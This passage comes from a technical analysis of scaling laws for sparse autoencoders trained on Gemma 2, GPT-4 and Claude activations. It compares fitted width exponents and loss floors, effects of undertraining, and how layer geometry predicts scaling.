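| 65,536 | all 26 | 20 | 8 billion | 9.8 billion | 81% |
| 131,072 | 12 | all 42 | 8 billion | 15.5 billion | 52% |
| 262,144 | 12 | 20 | 8 billion | 24 billion | 33% |
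| 524,288 | 12 | 20 | 8 billion | 38 billion | 21% |
| 1,048,576 | 5, 12, 19 | 9, 20, 31 | 16 billion | 60 billion | 27% |

Zaher and colleagues do the same calculation for the widest dictionaries and also get about a quarter. By this rule, the dictionaries with 524,288 latents are even further from convergence, because their budget stayed at 8 billion tokens.

The learning rate could add to the problem. Lieberum and colleagues used 0.00007 for every run, but under OpenAI's 1/√n rule the highest usable rate for the widest dictionary is one-eighth of that for the narrowest.

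A penalty λ on each active latent sets the sparsity, so L0 could change with width, as it can in Anthropic's autoencoders. It seems to have changed little. At layer 20 of the 9B model, λ = 0.0006 gave an L0 of about 50 at all six widths from 16,384 to 524,288. The autoencoders with 1 million latents used a different set of penalties, so comparing them with the others at the same L0 requires interpolation.

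### No joint law in either Gemma Scope report

The Gemma Scope report plots error against L0, with a separate curve for each width. Its main measure of error is how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The second is the normalised MSE that OpenAI uses. Lieberum and colleagues note that wider dictionaries reconstruct better at a given sparsity, but they don't fit an equation to the curves.

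McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the suite to five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They don't fit a joint law either, although their grid would suit one. At four layers of each model, the residual-stream autoencoders have four widths (about 16,000, 65,000, 262,000 and 1 million) and three target values of L0 (10, 50 and 150). The widths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and four are enough to estimate a floor and still test it. For one combination of width and L0, the release also includes repeat runs with different random seeds, which would make it possible to estimate the noise.

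A law fitted to these autoencoders would still be hard to compare with OpenAI's, because the autoencoders were trained for more than reconstruction and sparsity. McDougall and colleagues used a Matryoshka loss, which also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself. They also penalized latents that are active too often, and with an aggressive version of this penalty, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens. Both changes probably reduced reconstruction accuracy, by an amount that may depend on width.

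### Fitting 68 layers separately

Zaher and colleagues measured the errors of 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, 312 from the 2B model and 532 from the 9B model. They used 50,000 activation vectors per layer from C4, a collection of web text, and repeated the measurements on Wikipedia articles.

Most layers have autoencoders of only two widths: 16,384 and 65,536 in the 2B model, and 16,384 and 131,072 in the 9B model. The main analysis therefore uses the four-parameter form, which has no floor.

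At k = 50, the exponent starts high near the input, falls to a low in the middle layers, rises to a second peak about five sixths of the way through the network, and drops again in the final layers. But in the first two layers of the 9B model, the dictionary with 131,072 latents had a higher loss on C4 than the one with 16,384, so the slope between them has the wrong sign.

The paper doesn't list the 68 exponents, but we can estimate their spread from its AIC values. If a fit predicts the same exponent at every layer, its residual variance is the variance between layers, so the AIC implies a standard deviation of about 0.09 in the 2B model and 0.10 in the 9B model. Changing the text used to measure the error moved the typical exponent by less than 0.005, so most of this variation is real. A law fitted at one layer, including OpenAI's, could therefore be badly wrong a few layers away.

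The same calculation for the interaction term, γ, gives a standard deviation across layers of 0.009 in the 2B model and 0.020 in the 9B model. Without a floor, OpenAI's equation for GPT-4 gives a γ of −0.018 over the 9B model's two widths, so the variation between the 9B model's layers is about as large as the size of γ in GPT-4. Some of this variation is probably noise, since γ is harder to estimate than the exponent at a single k.

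### Predicting the exponent from the shape of the activations

Zaher and colleagues wanted to know why the exponent varies, so they computed the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each layer and three other measures of their shape:

- **Curvature** compares each activation's 30 nearest neighbours with its 200 nearest. If the surface is curved, a flat approximation misses more of the variance in the larger group.
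- **Tangent variation** is how much the best flat approximation turns between neighbouring points.
- **Heterogeneity** is how much the estimated dimension varies within a small neighbourhood.

They then used linear regression to predict the scaling parameters from these measures, leaving out one layer at a time. The table gives the R² on the layers left out. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction.

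| Predicted parameter | 2B, curvature only | 2B, all four | 9B, curvature only | 9B, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width exponent at k = 50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| βn | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| γ | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Curvature predicts the exponent very well. Given the spread between layers, these R² values imply a typical error of about 0.014 for a left-out layer in the 2B model and 0.038 in the 9B model. Adding the other three measures made the predictions worse in five of the six comparisons, because all four measures tend to rise and fall together.

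Geometry predicts the exponent better than it predicts βn and γ, even though the exponent is calculated from them. This is because βn is an extrapolation to k = 1, and errors in βn and γ mostly cancel at k = 50. The individual coefficients are noisier than the exponent, so it is better to compare exponents at a stated k.

Leaving out one layer is also an easy test, because neighbouring layers have almost the same exponent. Zaher and colleagues ran a harder test, leaving out blocks of six to eleven adjacent layers and the layer on either side of each block. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together still gave an R² of 0.83 in the 2B model and 0.96 in the 9B model. A cubic curve in depth had fitted the full set of layers well, but in this test its R² was only −0.29 in the 2B model and 0.18 in the 9B model.

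This suggests that geometry captures something a smooth function of depth does not. However, geometry didn't predict the small variation in the exponent that remained after fitting a flexible curve in depth, and depth didn't predict what remained after fitting geometry. With so few layers, and neighbouring layers so similar, these data can't fully separate geometry from depth.

The regression also transfers between the models. The version with curvature alone predicts the 9B exponents with an R² of 0.92 when fitted to the 2B layers, and the 2B exponents with an R² of 0.97 when fitted to the 9B layers. But both models belong to the same family, and their autoencoders share a training recipe with the same uneven token budgets. A test on another family, with converged autoencoders, would give much stronger evidence about whether the relation is general.

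### The with-floor fits at six layers

Six layers have SAEs of at least three widths, so Zaher and colleagues fitted the six-parameter form to those layers. In the 2B model at k = 50, the exponents are much higher when the fit includes a floor. The exponents fitted with a floor are also nearly the same at all three layers, whereas those fitted without one differ by almost a factor of two.

The paper plots the fitted floors and discusses their order without printing their values. The two exponents are enough to work out how large the floor is relative to the total loss, however. Let r be the ratio of the two widths, R₂ the reducible loss at the larger one, and α₀ the no-floor exponent. Then

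B/R₂ = (r^α − r^α₀) / (r^α₀ − 1)

The table applies this to the least curved and the most curved of the three 2B layers and compares them with OpenAI's equation over the same widths.

| At k = 50 | Least curved 2B layer | Most curved 2B layer | OpenAI's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent without a floor | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.104 |
| Exponent with a floor | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.181 |
| Floor as a share of the loss at 65,536 latents | 46% | 76% | 46% |
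| Predicted cut in loss from 65,536 to 1,048,576 latents | 35% | 16% | 21% |

The last row shows why a with-floor exponent alone is a poor guide to how much width helps. The most curved layer has the highest exponent in the table but the smallest predicted improvement, because the exponent applies to only a quarter of that layer's loss.

In the regressions, curvature predicts the no-floor exponent, but in these fits the reducible loss falls at almost the same rate at all three layers, regardless of curvature. The curved layers look slower in the no-floor fits because their fitted floors are higher. Zaher and colleagues draw the same conclusion, which agrees with their experiment on synthetic surfaces, where curvature mainly affected the error left at the largest width.

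In both models, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension have higher fitted floors, and the order is the same at k = 32, 50, 64 and 75. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three layers can be ordered in only six ways, so a match in both models would happen by chance once in 36 times. The four values of k aren't independent tests, since they all come from a single fitted surface. Curvature and intrinsic dimension aren't independent tests either, since they rank the layers identically.

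The AIC comparison with rival forms, which favoured the with-floor form at five of the six layers, has a similar weakness. Four of the six layers have only three widths, which leaves no spare data to test the shape of the curve at a given k. One rival form, a sum of two power laws, has four unknowns at each k. Only layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, with seven widths each, can distinguish a constant floor from a slow decline, and their widest dictionaries are the least well trained.

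### Testing the match with OpenAI's exponent

At k = 50, OpenAI's equation gives a width exponent of 0.181. The second peak in the Gemma profiles, at about the same relative depth as OpenAI's layer, is about 0.15. Zaher and colleagues suggest that this similarity may hold across architectures, though they note that the comparison uses a single OpenAI value.

The 0.15 comes from a fit without a floor, while the 0.181 describes only the part of OpenAI's loss above the floor. To compare them fairly, we can calculate OpenAI's total loss, including the floor, at the Gemma widths and take its slope. OpenAI's equation predicts a loss of 0.480 at 16,384 latents, 0.416 at 65,536 and 0.390 at 131,072, which gives the values in the middle two rows.

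| Comparison at k = 50 | Gemma 2 | OpenAI | Gemma minus OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published: Gemma without a floor, OpenAI with one | about 0.15 | 0.181 | −0.03 |
| Both without a floor, 2B widths | about 0.15 | 0.104 | +0.05 |
| Both without a floor, 9B widths | about 0.15 | 0.100 | +0.05 |
| Both with a floor, three 2B layers | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.181 | +0.20 to +0.22 |

This calculation uses published numbers, and no one has remeasured the GPT-4 autoencoders. Rounding in OpenAI's coefficients is far too small to explain the gap. The choice of widths doesn't explain it either. OpenAI's curve is steeper between 2,048 and 16,384 latents, but even there the slope is only 0.117.

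Without a floor, the Gemma exponent is about one and a half times OpenAI's. With a floor, it is more than twice OpenAI's, although none of the three 2B layers is at the depth of the peak. The closest, layer 19, is 76% of the way through the network, while OpenAI's layer is at 83%.

The reversal undermines the paper's explanation of the gap. Zaher and colleagues give two reasons why their exponent might be lower than OpenAI's, the first being that leaving out a floor lowers an exponent. That is true, but when neither fit has a floor, both exponents are lowered. If the missing floor explained the gap, adding one to the Gemma fits should have raised their exponents to about 0.18, but at the three 2B layers it raised them to nearly 0.40.

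Their second reason is that OpenAI's TopK autoencoders have steeper curves than ReLU ones, and possibly than JumpReLU ones too. This would make the Gemma exponent lower than OpenAI's, so it can't explain why the exponent is higher. The shortage of training tokens at 65,536 and 131,072 latents can't explain it either, because it flattens the Gemma curves.

The size of the language model is a better candidate, since Gao and colleagues found lower width exponents in larger models and GPT-4 is presumably far larger than either Gemma model. But the 2B and 9B Gemma models have about the same exponent at this depth, although their different widths and token budgets might hide an effect of size.

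### What undertraining does to the with-floor exponent

Training on too few tokens lowers the fitted exponent if the scaling law has no floor term, but can raise it if the law includes one. If the widest dictionary stops training too early, its loss is too high and the curve seems to level off sooner. A fit with a floor term can then produce a higher floor and a larger exponent.

OpenAI's equation shows how strong this effect can be. At layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model, the three widths are 16,384, 65,536 and 1,048,576. The equation's losses at those widths, with k = 50, are 0.480, 0.416 and 0.327. Suppose that the first two autoencoders have converged and the widest has not:

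| Excess loss at 1,048,576 latents | Fitted exponent | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 3% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 9% | 0.39 | 0.33 |

With an excess of 9%, a family that follows OpenAI's law would produce an exponent like those of the 2B layers. Its apparent floor would be 78% of the loss at 65,536 latents, close to the 76% calculated for the most curved layer.

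Nobody has measured the excess for Gemma Scope, but 9% is plausible for a dictionary trained on a quarter of the tokens it needs. In the Llama experiments on token budgets, halving the tokens from 1.28 billion to 640 million raised the error of a dictionary with 128,000 latents by 3%. A further fivefold cut raised it by another 13%.

The training schedule could therefore account for most of the difference between 0.181 and 0.40 at the most curved layer. It can't account for everything, because the least curved layer has a no-floor exponent of 0.23, more than twice OpenAI's value, between two widths that both received most of the tokens they needed.

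### Differences in the loss and the data

The two groups also normalise the error differently. OpenAI uses the mean baseline, while Zaher and colleagues use the squared length of each token's activation. They average only the middle 90% of the values because a few tokens with unusually long or short activations would otherwise dominate.

The choice of denominator wouldn't change OpenAI's exponents, but it changes how much each token counts for the Gemma vectors, which vary in length. Trimming could also affect the exponent if width helps unusual tokens more or less than ordinary ones. Zaher and colleagues found that medians and a measure based only on angles gave almost the same relation between geometry and the exponent. This supports their main result, but it doesn't show that the exponents themselves would stay the same under OpenAI's definition.

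The training losses also weighted tokens differently. OpenAI scaled each vector to unit length, which gave all tokens equal weight, whereas Lieberum and colleagues divided all the vectors at a site by one constant, which left long vectors with more influence on the loss. The Gemma autoencoders therefore minimised a different average from the one used in the scaling fit.

OpenAI also used passages of 64 tokens, while the Gemma Scope report measures errors on sequences of 1,024 tokens. In those sequences, the residual-stream error rises quickly over the first few tokens and then more slowly. It is unknown whether sequence length changes the slope as well as the error.

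### OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemma Scope side by side

The Gemma Scope column covers both the released autoencoders and the later fits. Values marked "calculated" follow from published numbers but do not appear in the papers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | GPT-4, residual stream, five sixths of the way through | Claude 3 Sonnet, residual stream, middle layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, residual stream, every layer |
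| Architecture | TopK | ReLU with an L1 penalty | JumpReLU with an L0 penalty |
| Held fixed as width changes | k | λ = 5 | L0, by interpolation after training |
| Loss | Squared error divided by the error of predicting the mean | Squared error plus the L1 penalty | Squared error divided by squared length, trimmed average |
| Widths | Between 1,000 and 1 million on the chart | Not given for the sweep; 1, 4 and 34 million for the final autoencoders | 16,384 to 1,048,576, but only two at most layers |
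| L0 | 32 to 512 | Below 300 for the final autoencoders | 16 to 192 in the with-floor fits |
| Training rule | To convergence | Best loss for a given amount of compute | 4, 8 or 16 billion tokens, depending on width |
| Fitted form | Power law in width plus a floor, both depending on k | Power law in compute | No floor at 68 layers; with a floor at six |
| Exponent without a floor, k = 50 | 0.10 (calculated) | Not published | About 0.15 at the second peak; 0.12 to 0.23 at three 2B layers |
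| Exponent with a floor, k = 50 | 0.181 (calculated) | Not published | 0.38 to 0.40 at three 2B layers |
| Floor, k = 50 | 0.19 (calculated) | Not published | 46% to 76% of the loss at 65,536 latents, for two 2B layers (calculated) |

The no-floor exponents for OpenAI and Gemma Scope are the safest pair to compare because they cover the same widths at the same k and aren't affected by a constant factor in the loss. The comparison can show that the slopes differ but not why, because the language models, architecture and training all differ too.

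The exponents from fits with a floor describe the same quantity in principle, but the Gemma values depend on the widest dictionaries, which are undertrained. GPT-4's raw floor of 0.19 can't be compared directly with the Gemma floors because the denominators differ. Using the floor's share of the total loss avoids most of that problem, but undertraining still affects that share.

Anthropic's column can't be used to compare exponents or floors, because its power law is a function of compute and its loss includes a penalty whose share of the total changes along the curve. Only its widths and L0 values are comparable with those in the other two columns, and its smallest final autoencoder is as wide as the largest in Gemma Scope.
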